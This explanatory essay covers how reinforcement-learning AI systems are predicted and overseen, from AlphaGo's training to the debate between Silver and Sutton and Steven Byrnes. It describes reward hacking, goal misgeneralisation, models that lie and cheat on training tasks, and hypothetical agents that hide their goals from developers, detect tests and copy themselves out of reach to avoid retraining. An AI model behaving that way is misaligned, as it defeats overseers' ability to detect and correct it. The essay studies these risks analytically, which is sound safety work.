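# Predicting and Overseeing AI Systems That Learn from Their Own Experience

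## What it means to predict a system that learns from its own experience

An AI system can learn from examples of what people have done, or from what happens when it acts. Developers at first trained language models, the programs behind chatbots, mostly on examples, in the form of an enormous amount of human writing. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system instead learns by trying actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Developers now add a great deal of RL after training on human writing, and a few researchers want to drop the human writing altogether.

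That makes it harder to predict what a system will do, because people can no longer assume that it will do roughly what a person would. How much harder depends on what one is trying to predict. The board game Go is a good first example because researchers have built very strong Go programs both with and without human examples, and have measured how the programs differ.

### Learning from people, then from reward

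*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program trained in stages. Explaining those stages introduces most of the subject's vocabulary.

A *policy* is whatever turns a situation into a choice of action. AlphaGo's first policy was a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, which gave a probability to every legal move in a board position. AlphaGo's developers took 30 million positions from games people had played online and adjusted the network to make the human's move more probable in each. The finished network picked the human's move in 57% of positions it had not been trained on. This stage trained the network only to match human moves, not to win, so if people often make a certain mistake, a network trained this way will make it too.

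The team then copied the network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself, which is *self-play*. The *reward* was +1 for winning the game and −1 for losing it. Moves before the end earned nothing, and a win by forty points earned no more than a win by half a point. The two kinds of training come down to two short formulas, in which $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to move $a$ in position $s$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers:

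$$\text{imitation:}\quad \Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial \log p(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta} \qquad\qquad \text{RL:}\quad \Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial \log p(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, z$$

On the left, $a$ is a move that a person played, and training always makes it more probable. On the right, $a$ is a move that the program itself played, and $z$ is the result of the game. Training makes every move of a won game more probable, including the blunders, and every move of a lost game less probable, including the good ones. Good moves become more probable than bad ones only over a very large number of games. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the network it had started from.

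A reward that arrives only at the end of a game gives little guidance during it. A *value function* gives the expected result from any position if play continues under a given policy. The team trained a separate network to estimate this function. Their first attempt, using complete human games, failed because the network memorised outcomes, with an error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When they instead used 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, the two errors were almost equal, at about 0.23.

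Today's leading language models follow the same order. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word of mostly human-written text, which plays the role that human games played for AlphaGo. RL comes afterwards. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) describes a common form of it, in which human evaluators mark the model's outputs up or down. Other RL needs no evaluator. For example, a coding system can run the program it has written, and the reward can depend on whether the program works. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call such a reward *grounded* because it comes from events in the environment, not from a person's opinion of an action before anyone knows its results.

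### Move 37

AlphaGo did not simply play the move that its policy rated highest. Before each move it ran a search, simulating many continuations and steering towards the candidate with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions that the simulations reached through that move, and $N$ is the number of simulations that have already tried it. $P$ is a starting probability from the network that imitated people, so AlphaGo's search used an estimate of what a human would play. The RL network was the stronger player, but AlphaGo played better when the imitating network supplied $P$. Silver and colleagues wrote that this was presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one.

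A slightly later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes this version as mostly similar to the published one, with larger networks and more training. Its 37th move in the second game became famous. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data", which presumably means the output of the network trained to imitate human players.

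A search that leans on human habits can still arrive at a move that humans almost never make, because a move's bonus $u$ shrinks as its simulations accumulate. On the formula above, and with evaluations equal, a move with a starting probability of one half needs about 5,000 simulations before its bonus falls to that of an untried move at 1 in 10,000. The search then tries the unlikely move, and if the evaluations come back high, the move's high $Q$ leads the search to keep choosing it. Bailey reasons similarly in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's value must have been very high to overcome such a low probability.

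The 1 in 10,000 figure is an estimate of how likely a person was to play the move, and it doesn't measure how likely AlphaGo was to play it. People can still find moves rated this unlikely. Google gave the same figure for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

### Without the human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games at all. It started from random play. In each position, a search guided by the current network produces a set of move probabilities, $\pi$, that is usually better than the network's own first guess, $p$. The program picks its move from $\pi$, plays the game out and records the winner, $z$. Training then minimises

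$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the network's value estimate, $v$, towards the actual result. The middle term pulls $p$ towards $\pi$, and the last term keeps the network's weights small. The program still learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network a better target to copy.

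After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 after 40 days, compared with 3,739 for the version that had defeated Lee. Elo measures playing strength, and a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

To find out what human data contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's on human games and tested both on games between professionals. The human-trained network predicted the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network and 51.3% for a larger version. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within a day. Its network also predicted the winners of those professional games with lower error, 0.177 against 0.207 (these figures are from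 the paper's table; a sentence in its text reverses the comparison). Training on human games therefore made the network better at predicting human moves but worse at playing Go.

The team took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero's strategy might be "qualitatively different to human play". That is probably right, though the gap is only a few percentage points, and a program far stronger than any human still agreed with professionals about half the time. We can't tell from the percentages whether the disagreements were on the moves that decided games. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that people are taught among their first lessons, late in its training.

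The team used no human data but still provided human input. They gave the program the rules, let the search use them, and exploited the fact that a Go position is equivalent when rotated or reflected. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presents AlphaZero, a generic version of the method for chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go.

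### Four things to predict about one game

Someone forecasting AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol could try to predict, among other things, how capable AlphaGo was. Experts had underestimated this, thinking that a program that could beat a professional was at least a decade away. Even after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, two specialists in game-playing programs, Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland, expected Lee to win, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

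A good estimate of two players' strength gives the odds of each winning, even if we can't predict their moves. A player with a 200-point Elo lead wins about three games in four. Someone who knew AlphaGo's rating but not how it would open could sensibly have bet on it in game two against Lee Sedol, though the same bet would have lost in game four.

Forecasting the system's actions is a different task. Kahn recounts that the experts commenting on the game were sure AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, so they failed to recognise a good move even after it was played. Even running an identical copy of the program on the same position can predict the wrong move, because AlphaGo's search involves random sampling. Running a copy also amounts to letting the system act and watching what happens, which is useful only where the copy can do no harm.

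Another thing to predict is what AlphaGo would pursue in a situation that its training had not included. Suppose the organisers had changed the rules so that the margin of victory counted, and DeepMind had left the trained program as it was. One person who had studied its games might describe it as playing for territory, and another as playing to win. Nearly all of its past games fit both descriptions, because the side that controls more of the board wins. The descriptions give different predictions when a safe win by half a point competes with a risky win by thirty. AlphaGo's reward ignored the margin, so one would forecast the safe half point, and in Go that forecast is probably right. But it is an inference from the training, and training on a reward does not guarantee a system that pursues the same thing everywhere. *Goal misgeneralisation* is the failure in which a system in new situations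 pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

A developer often doesn't need to predict a system's individual moves. DeepMind did not need to foresee move 37 to be pleased with it, because AlphaGo reached the result the team wanted. But this depends on the reward matching the designers' purpose, as it does in Go. In other settings, a system may earn reward in a way its designers did not intend, which is called *reward hacking*, so even a confident forecast that it will score well does not show that it will do what they want. An Elo rating measures only a system's *capability*, or what it can do. Researchers therefore distinguish capability from *propensity*, or what the system tends to do when nothing forces the choice.

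### Predicting, understanding and overseeing

Predicting a system means saying beforehand what it will do. Understanding it means being able to explain why it does so. Overseeing it means being able to check what it does and to stop or change it. Any one of these is possible without the other two, though discussions of AI safety tend to treat them as one.

Elo ratings can predict the results of Go games without explaining them. They are calculated from wins and losses, and the person who compiles them needs no knowledge of Go and has no control over the players. Understanding can come after the event. Players of all levels have examined move 37 since the match, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. A student can now see why the move was strong without having predicted it or been able to prevent it.

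AlphaGo Zero's training included a form of oversight that did not depend on prediction. Each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. Software ran this check under a rule that people had set, and could reject a new version. The check worked without anyone having to predict or understand the moves, though it relied on Go having a clear winner. Human judgement might well have done worse in the same role, because people can steer a system without understanding what they are judging, and may steer it the wrong way. Kahn observes that evaluators of the kind who rate language models might have marked move 37 down because it looked like an error.

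Silver and Sutton favour learning from experience and think that people can correct such systems along the way. But they concede that agents acting on their own for long periods leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. They also concede, as a separate point, that moving away from human data and human modes of thinking may make systems harder to interpret.

### Two kinds of system in late 2026

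The leading models of late 2026 broadly follow AlphaGo rather than AlphaGo Zero, in that they train on human data first and then go through heavy RL. In the newsletter issue *AI #197*, Zvi names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a base model is one that has only been pretrained, so OpenAI evidently still builds on pretraining. Outsiders can't easily establish how much of a leading model's ability comes from RL. The human data can be a very small share of the total. By Silver and Sutton's account, AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs created by people, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more. "Experience-trained system" is a fair label for a system like AlphaProof,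 since its abilities come mainly from the results of its own actions.

Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, aims to build a system that learns entirely from its own experience. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes the goal as a system that discovers all knowledge this way, with "No pre-training. No imitation." The company's founder, David Silver, led the Go work at DeepMind and is the first author of the AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero papers. The company was formed in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round to date, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Google Cloud is to provide the computing infrastructure (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence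 bet on Google Cloud*). The company's announcements so far have covered money, staff and computing power, but not a trained system. Richard Sutton has also cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes.

Evidence about one of these kinds of system may not apply to the other. AlphaZero learned in a closed world with exact rules and a single reward, so a finding about it may not hold for a language model that started from human writing and has many rewards that are partly matters of opinion. Conversely, a language model can write out its reasoning before it answers (its *chain of thought*), and people can read it because the model learned its language from people. A system that had never learned a human language would produce no such text. Its choices might still overlap with human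 ones. AlphaGo Zero's moves matched those of professionals in about half of positions, but that figure is for Go, where the program and the professionals were playing the same game.

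## The view that a learning agent can be corrected as it learns

David Silver and Richard Sutton expect learning from experience to take AI well past human ability, and they think people can steer such systems by correcting them along the way. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, pioneered reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. They made this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a chapter for an MIT Press book. They ran no experiments for it, so they based it on reasoning and on what earlier systems such as AlphaZero had done.

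### Why human judgement sets a ceiling

Silver and Sutton's argument is partly that human data is running out. They think AI developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the writing that could still improve a strong system. But they would object to the usual training even if the supply were endless, because its reward comes from what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert grades a system's answer before anyone has acted on it.

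In the RL formula for AlphaGo, this means replacing the result of the game, $z$, with an expert's opinion of the move. Suppose a medical system proposes an unusual treatment that would work better than the standard one, but the doctor marking the proposal thinks it is a mistake and gives it a low mark. The system becomes less likely to make such proposals. Nobody tries the treatment, so the doctor doesn't find out that it works and the system can't learn from the result. More training of this kind only makes the system better at proposing treatments the doctor approves of.

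Silver and Sutton's argument shows that a system will struggle to learn anything its raters can't recognise as good in advance, as with move 37. They call the resulting ceiling "impenetrable", and at one point they write that agents trained this way cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. That is too strong, because people often recognise a good idea they would never have had themselves, and a rater can reward it.

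A grounded reward avoids the problem because it arrives after the action has had its effect. A person can still provide one. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who grades the cake from its recipe is prejudging. Silver and Sutton's plan for steering AI depends on reports like the cake-eater's.

### What they expect to change

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to differ from chatbots in how long they learn, what they can do, what rewards them and how they reason.

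A chatbot mostly has short exchanges and carries little from one to the next. The agents they have in mind would learn from a continuous stream of experience, adapting over months or years as they pursue long-term goals. A single step might do no good, or even some harm, and still be part of a plan that works. That makes the agent harder to supervise, because someone who sees only that step can't easily tell whether it serves the plan or is a mistake.

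These agents would also act on the world directly. They would run code and operate other software, and a scientific agent might point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. Their rewards would come from measurements such as exam results, energy consumption, profit or carbon dioxide levels.

The remaining change is to how agents reason. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect agents to discover more efficient ones. They also worry that agents trained to reason like people will inherit people's errors. An agent trained to reason as people did 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same. One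 method is to give the agent a *world model*, a learned simulation that predicts the results of actions it might take. A health agent could use one to estimate how a suggestion would affect a user's sleep and what the user would say about it.

### Steering by adjusting the reward

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent that always pursued one measured quantity would be no use as a general assistant, and they sketch an alternative. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness". A neural network then acts as the reward function. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number, which the agent learns to increase. For the fitness goal, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. Meanwhile, the user reports how satisfied they are, and those reports are used to adjust the reward function.

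Silver and Sutton describe this as two-level optimisation and give no equations. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements:

$$R_w = w_1 x_{\text{steps}} + w_2 x_{\text{sleep}} + w_3 x_{\text{heart}}$$

$$\text{lower level:}\quad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R_w \mid \pi] \qquad\qquad \text{upper level:}\quad \max_{w}\ U(\pi_w)$$

At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy $\pi_w$ that earns the most reward under the current weights $w$. At the upper level, the system looks for the weights whose resulting behaviour gives the user the most satisfaction, $U$.

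Here is their fitness example with invented numbers. The user starts at 6,000 steps a day, 7 hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 70 beats a minute. The reward counts each extra thousand steps, each extra hour of sleep and each beat a minute by which the heart rate falls. The agent has narrowed its options to two routines.

| Routine (all figures invented) | Steps a day | Hours of sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Reward with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
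|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard runs late in the evening | 12,000 | 5.5 | 71 | 3.1 | 0.15 |
| Brisk walks at lunchtime | 9,000 | 7.5 | 67 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

In the first round, the weights are 0.6 on steps, 0.2 on sleep and 0.2 on heart rate. The late runs score $0.6 \times 6 - 0.2 \times 1.5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 3.1$, which is higher than the walks' score, so the agent recommends the runs. After a month the user is sleeping badly, complains of exhaustion and rates the agent 3 out of 10. The system changes the weights to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. In the second round the walks score much higher than the runs, and a month later the user rates the agent 8.

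In the first month, the agent was working properly, but the reward it maximised was wrong. To correct it, the user only had to notice that they were tired and report it. They didn't have to know that late runs would ruin their sleep, or what the right weights were. The agent took measurements every day for two months, while the user gave feedback twice. This is what Silver and Sutton mean when they write that a little human data may support a great deal of autonomous learning.

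The example makes the upper level look easier than it is. A score of 3 alone doesn't show which weight is wrong. The word "exhaustion" helps if the network can connect it to sleep. Without such a hint, the system might have to try several sets of weights for a month each. A real reward network would also have far more than three weights to adjust.

In practice, people can correct an agent throughout its life only if it keeps learning, and current neural networks do this badly. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton acknowledged that the field does not yet have reliable continual learning. Networks forget old things as they learn new ones, or lose the ability to learn. His cofounder at Oak Lab, Khurram Javed, explains in Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It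 Again* that updating a whole model on one new example damages what it had already learned. An agent with this weakness might lose an earlier correction while learning a later one. Sutton thinks the right algorithms can solve the problem, but he has no large-scale system to show yet.

### Three arguments that experience makes AI safer

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks, but they argue that it may also bring some safety benefits, starting with the agent's ability to adapt. A learning agent can notice and adjust when a piece of hardware fails or a pandemic changes how people live, whereas a fixed system carries on as before. They suggest that an agent could likewise recognise when its behaviour is causing people concern or distress, and change it.

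Whether it would do so depends on the reward. In the first month of the fitness example, the user's exhaustion barely reduced the agent's reward. An agent that can predict a complaint might also find ways to prevent it without preventing the harm. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises this objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

They also argue that people can often correct a faulty reward in steps. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They say that under their scheme, people would show concern well before that point, and the system would modify the reward in response. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone gaming the system. They add that, as with human goals,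 there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The comparison is most convincing when mistakes are easy to see and do little harm, like a month of poor sleep.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also argues that the need for physical experiments may limit how fast AI can improve itself. Even if an AI designs a new drug, somebody still has to run the trials, and those can't be completed overnight. The argument is reasonable for drugs, but it doesn't apply to work that needs no physical experiment. AlphaGo Zero needed only days of simulated play, and AlphaProof could check its proofs entirely in software. Much of AI research is programming and mathematics, so the limit may be weakest for the work AI would do to improve itself.

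Silver and Sutton concede two drawbacks, fewer chances to intervene and systems that are harder to interpret, and both make the agent harder to correct. The fitness user could tell that something was wrong because they felt tired. If an agent has been running a laboratory for a year, the person who should complain has to understand enough of the work to notice a problem.

### What developers would still have to predict

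If correction works, developers need to predict much less. Nobody at the fitness company has to foresee the late-night runs. They need to know that someone will notice a bad result before the damage is permanent, and that the agent will change when its reward does. The total damage is roughly the daily harm multiplied by the number of days it takes to notice and correct it.

Those are still predictions, and they can be wrong. Suppose the agent's routine wears out the user's knee over two years. Steps, sleep and heart rate all improve, and the user is very happy with the routine every month until the knee gives out. Changing the three weights would not have helped, because none of the measurements tracked the knee. Silver and Sutton's reward network could add a new measurement, but only after something had drawn attention to the problem.

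Predicting which harms might be slow or hidden is often easier than predicting an agent's actions. A doctor who doesn't know what exercise routine the agent will choose can still advise checking the knees. But that advice comes from experience with human exercise plans, and Silver and Sutton want agents that find strategies no human would think of. A list of the usual harms becomes less reliable as the agent's strategies become less familiar.

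Sutton's recent talks suggest he would not expect detailed prediction to work anyway. At MIT he argued that truly modelling other people or agents is intractable because their minds are as complex as one's own. He also wants agents to set their own sub-problems, as a baby does when it works out what a toy can do, so designers would not have specified the agent's intermediate goals. In Sequoia's interview, Javed extends the argument to machines, saying that two equally complex systems cannot model each other. A person would presumably do no better at forecasting a system more complex than themselves.

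This supports relying on correction, but it also weakens Silver and Sutton's first safety argument. If other minds are too complex to model, the agent will understand its user only roughly and may misjudge what will distress them. It would then need the user to complain, which would happen only after the harm.

### What they have said about safety since

Sutton's later statements are more about who should control AI than about correcting it. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urged people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and to seek decentralised cooperation. He called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, to be embraced with courage and pride. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a similar argument he made in Singapore in June 2025, that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised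 control, which authorities might abuse. He wanted people to change AI systems' environment, instead of the systems themselves, so that cooperating is rational for them.

This is hard to reconcile with a scheme whose purpose is to change the AI. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* quotes Sutton listing attempts to align AI systems "to people's goals" among the calls for centralised control, and the reward function that he and Silver proposed is meant to align an agent to its user's goals. The quote makes it harder to read him as objecting only to control from the centre, a reading that would leave each user free to adjust their own agent.

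He may be less attached to alignment than the 2025 paper suggests. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that alignment needn't be flawless and that people and AI systems can cooperate while wanting different things. He would treat some systems, though not self-driving cars, more as citizens than as tools. In an interview published in Japanese, IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he compares AI systems to children, whom parents guide and teach but who eventually become independent. On that view, people would eventually lose the power to correct an agent, and its safety would then depend on what it had learned by then.

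Silver has also expressed more concern, as Byrnes points out, by supporting a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now trying to build the kind of agent the 2025 paper describes. Sequoia Capital's announcement of its investment in the company covers how the system will learn but not how people will correct it.

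## The view that correction fails once the agent plans around it

Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future AI will learn mainly through reinforcement learning. He has spent years working on the safety of such systems, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to give one the goals its developers intend. In April 2025 he answered their paper with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. His argument comes down to six steps:

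1. Developers can reward only what they can measure, and a capable agent can often raise the measurement without doing what they wanted.
2. An agent chooses between plans using a learned estimate of their value, which may be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried.
3. So, without some new technique, a powerful agent trained by RL will probably end up with a goal its developers did not intend.
4. Developers currently deal with unintended goals by watching the agent, noticing bad behaviour and changing the training.
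5. An agent that plans well enough, and knows that developers do this, will plan around it as it would around any other obstacle.
6. RL alone gives the agent no separate reason to be honest or to care about people.

If all six are right, then beyond some level of ability developers will see good behaviour whether or not the agent's goals are good, and will no longer be able to correct the agent.

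### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

Reward hacking is the simpler of the two. Suppose the fitness agent's reward counts steps with a wearable tracker. Byrnes points out that an agent able to act in the physical world could take the tracker off the user and attach it to a paint shaker. In the earlier example, the corrected reward put a weight of 0.2 on steps, and lunchtime walks scored 1.75. A shaken tracker that records 60,000 steps a day (another invented figure) scores $0.2 \times 54 = 10.8$, even if sleep and heart rate stay the same. If the other weights don't change, shaking the tracker scores higher than walking until the weight on steps falls to about 0.02, when the reward hardly counts steps.

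That is why Byrnes isn't reassured by the two-level scheme, in which the user's satisfaction adjusts the weights. He imagines a version with a hundred weights and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting rewards something dangerous, choosing cleverly between them doesn't help. Making satisfaction the goal doesn't help either, because the system still has to measure satisfaction, and an agent could raise the measurement by threatening or manipulating the user.

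The claim depends heavily on the word "every". Lunchtime walks were a good result, but the agent that recommended them couldn't reach the tracker. Byrnes is talking about agents that can do far more than recommend, and he offers examples but no proof for his claim about them. He also admits that he may have misread the scheme, which Silver and Sutton describe only briefly.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. The reward cannot score a plan that the agent hasn't carried out, so the agent relies on a learned value function, like the one AlphaGo used to judge positions. Temporal-difference learning is a standard way to train one:

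$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

The agent has moved from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ and received reward $r$. The number $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The reward enters the formula only after the agent has acted. Until then, $V$ is a guess based on other situations, and an agent that invents new plans depends most on such guesses.

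Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from people, because he sees the human brain as running a form of RL with innate rewards for things like eating when hungry. An addictive drug would be very rewarding, yet many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward to match their values. We admire this in a person, but a developer would be less happy to see it in an agent whose reward function they had written.

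An agent that keeps learning will usually correct this kind of mistake, because once it tries a bad plan, the reward it receives improves its estimate. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that misgeneralisation matters in two situations: when the agent does something irreversible, such as editing its reward function or building another AI, and when it deliberately avoids the experience that would change its mind, like the person who never tries the drug.

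### Why fixing agents works now

Developers routinely fix agents that pursue the wrong goal. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent scored points by spinning in circles and hitting objects instead of following the course. A developer who sees this can add rewards for passing points along the course, or remove the objects, and then train the agent again. Byrnes calls this cycle of training, observing and fixing "the usual agent debugging loop". He expects it to keep working for quite a while and to make companies a lot of money. When a commenter raised the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model, he called it a minor problem that companies would soon fix without any new ideas.

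The loop works only if the developer sees the failure and can still change the agent. Nothing in the boat's training involved a developer, so the agent had no way to plan around one. An agent that could run a company for years would know that it had developers and roughly what would make them retrain it. Byrnes compares its planning to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. If its developers would object to what it is trying to do, a good plan includes keeping them from finding out, and perhaps copying itself somewhere they can't reach. The agent would have reason to do this because retraining would stop it from reaching its goal, even if it didn't hate anyone or fear being switched off.

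Byrnes expects the switch from useful to dangerous to be fairly sharp. Some agents might first try to hide something and fail, but he thinks developers would train away those visible failures with the same loop and conclude that they had solved the problem.

Under Silver and Sutton's scheme, developers need to know that someone will notice harm in time. If Byrnes is right, they must instead predict what an agent is trying to do before it becomes good enough to hide its goals.

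### Why good behaviour would be weak evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean record should reassure a developer:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong goal} \mid \text{clean record})}{P(\text{right goal} \mid \text{clean record})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong goal})}{P(\text{right goal})} \times \frac{P(\text{clean record} \mid \text{wrong goal})}{P(\text{clean record} \mid \text{right goal})}$$

Suppose the developer initially thinks the agent is equally likely to have a right or wrong goal, and that an agent with the right goal always behaves well. If an agent with the wrong goal would reveal it nine times in ten, a clean record lowers the chance of a wrong goal from 50% to about 9%. If it would reveal it only one time in a hundred, the same record lowers the chance to 49.7%. To judge how much evidence a clean record provides, the developer has to know how well the agent could hide a wrong goal, including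 whether it can recognise a test.

Training has the same difficulty. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes considers rewards that depend only on what an outside observer can see, as almost all current ones do. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying penalizes only the lies that are caught. No monitor catches everything, so an agent can sometimes get more reward by breaking the rules unnoticed. Byrnes expects training to push the agent towards following the rules only when someone might notice.

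Developers could set traps, offering the agent fake chances to misbehave and penalising it when it takes one. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doubts that it would change what the agent wants, just as a prisoner who has been caught trying to escape several times will still leave if a riot leaves the front door open.

The comparison to a prisoner is doubtful because he wanted freedom before anyone punished him for escaping, whereas training forms the agent's goals. Byrnes would answer that the agent will already have learned during training that undetected rule-breaking earns reward. If so, it matters how often and how early the agent breaks rules undetected, which developers can partly control. Byrnes calls his argument "not airtight", because RL often fails to find the strategy that would earn the most reward.

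### Why the decency of language models may not carry over

Most language models behave decently most of the time, which seems to be evidence against this view. In mid-2025 Byrnes agreed that they did and that their decency was generally not faked. He credits pretraining, which, like AlphaGo's training on human games, makes the model more likely to do what people did. A model that imitates kind people therefore produces kind sentences. Most of those people meant what they wrote, so their kindness didn't usually turn into betrayal when the situation changed, and the model learns that pattern too.

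An agent trained only by reward can watch the same people without becoming like them. Byrnes imagines it seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream. The agent learns that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds Ahmed standing there. This doesn't make it want to queue, though it may queue if it already wants ice cream. Most people would also feel some pull to do as Ahmed does. Byrnes thinks this is because humans find fitting in and being liked innately rewarding. He is trying to work out how to write something similar into an AI's reward function, which he says nobody yet knows how to do.

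How far this applies to a current model depends on how much of its ability comes from imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2* Byrnes put the share at 99%. He illustrated this with guesses at a model's chance of producing a difficult proof: $10^{-50}$ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RL on human or AI ratings, and 30% after RL on problems with checkable answers. Measured in factors of ten, pretraining supplies 47 of about 49.5, or 95%, a bit less than he claims. But for someone who needs the proof, the useful improvement is from 0.1% to 30%, which comes entirely from RL.

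Byrnes accepts that more RL should mean more concern. In February 2026 he restated his case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He argues that an AI can do impressive things either by imitating people who can do them or by searching for actions that bring about a result it wants, and that only the search can take it far past human knowledge. One commenter objected that RL's share in language models was growing, and that a model built on imitation might learn to pursue long-term results while keeping human-like goals.

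Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a simulated world for thousands of years and expects them to have developed new sciences by the end. He argued that some process would have to select which new ideas the models kept, and that over the centuries it would dilute whatever pretraining had given them. He may be right about thousands of years, but the thought experiment doesn't show how much of the models' decency would survive a few months of RL.

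### What rests on evidence

The evidence for reward hacking is strong. Besides the boat, one program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Byrnes notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted that language models lied and cheated to get through faulty training tasks. The debugging loop has a long record of success. For goal misgeneralisation, Byrnes cites a few AI examples but relies more on human behaviour.

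When he predicted that a powerful agent would plan around correction, he was reasoning about systems that nobody had built yet. The prediction is hard to fault if the agent plans well and has a long-term goal its developers would reject. The claim that RL will produce such a goal is weaker. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several rival views. Some researchers expect powerful AIs to pursue reward itself, others expect a mixture of habits tied to particular contexts, and others expect almost any long-term goal. An agent driven by habits might misbehave often without having a plan that correction would threaten.

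Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motivations that resemble reward-seeking. The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on its current task, so it might cheat on it but would have less reason to spend years deceiving its developers.

Byrnes is also less certain that the problem is unsolvable than his titles suggest. He concedes there is no direct evidence "either way" about how superintelligent agents would behave. He thinks a good reward function probably exists, because people learn from reward and many of them are kind.

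### Could developers correct agents in small steps?

A commenter on the April 2025 post suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might say his sketch isn't enough, but developers will have time to improve it before AI can do irreparable harm. Another researcher, replying to *Foom & Doom 2*, pointed out that before anyone builds a fully capable agent of this kind, they will have built a less capable one. That agent would presumably also be worse at hiding the problem, so developers could study it while it was still visible. Byrnes fears that developers would only train away the symptoms, but they could choose to stop and look for the cause.

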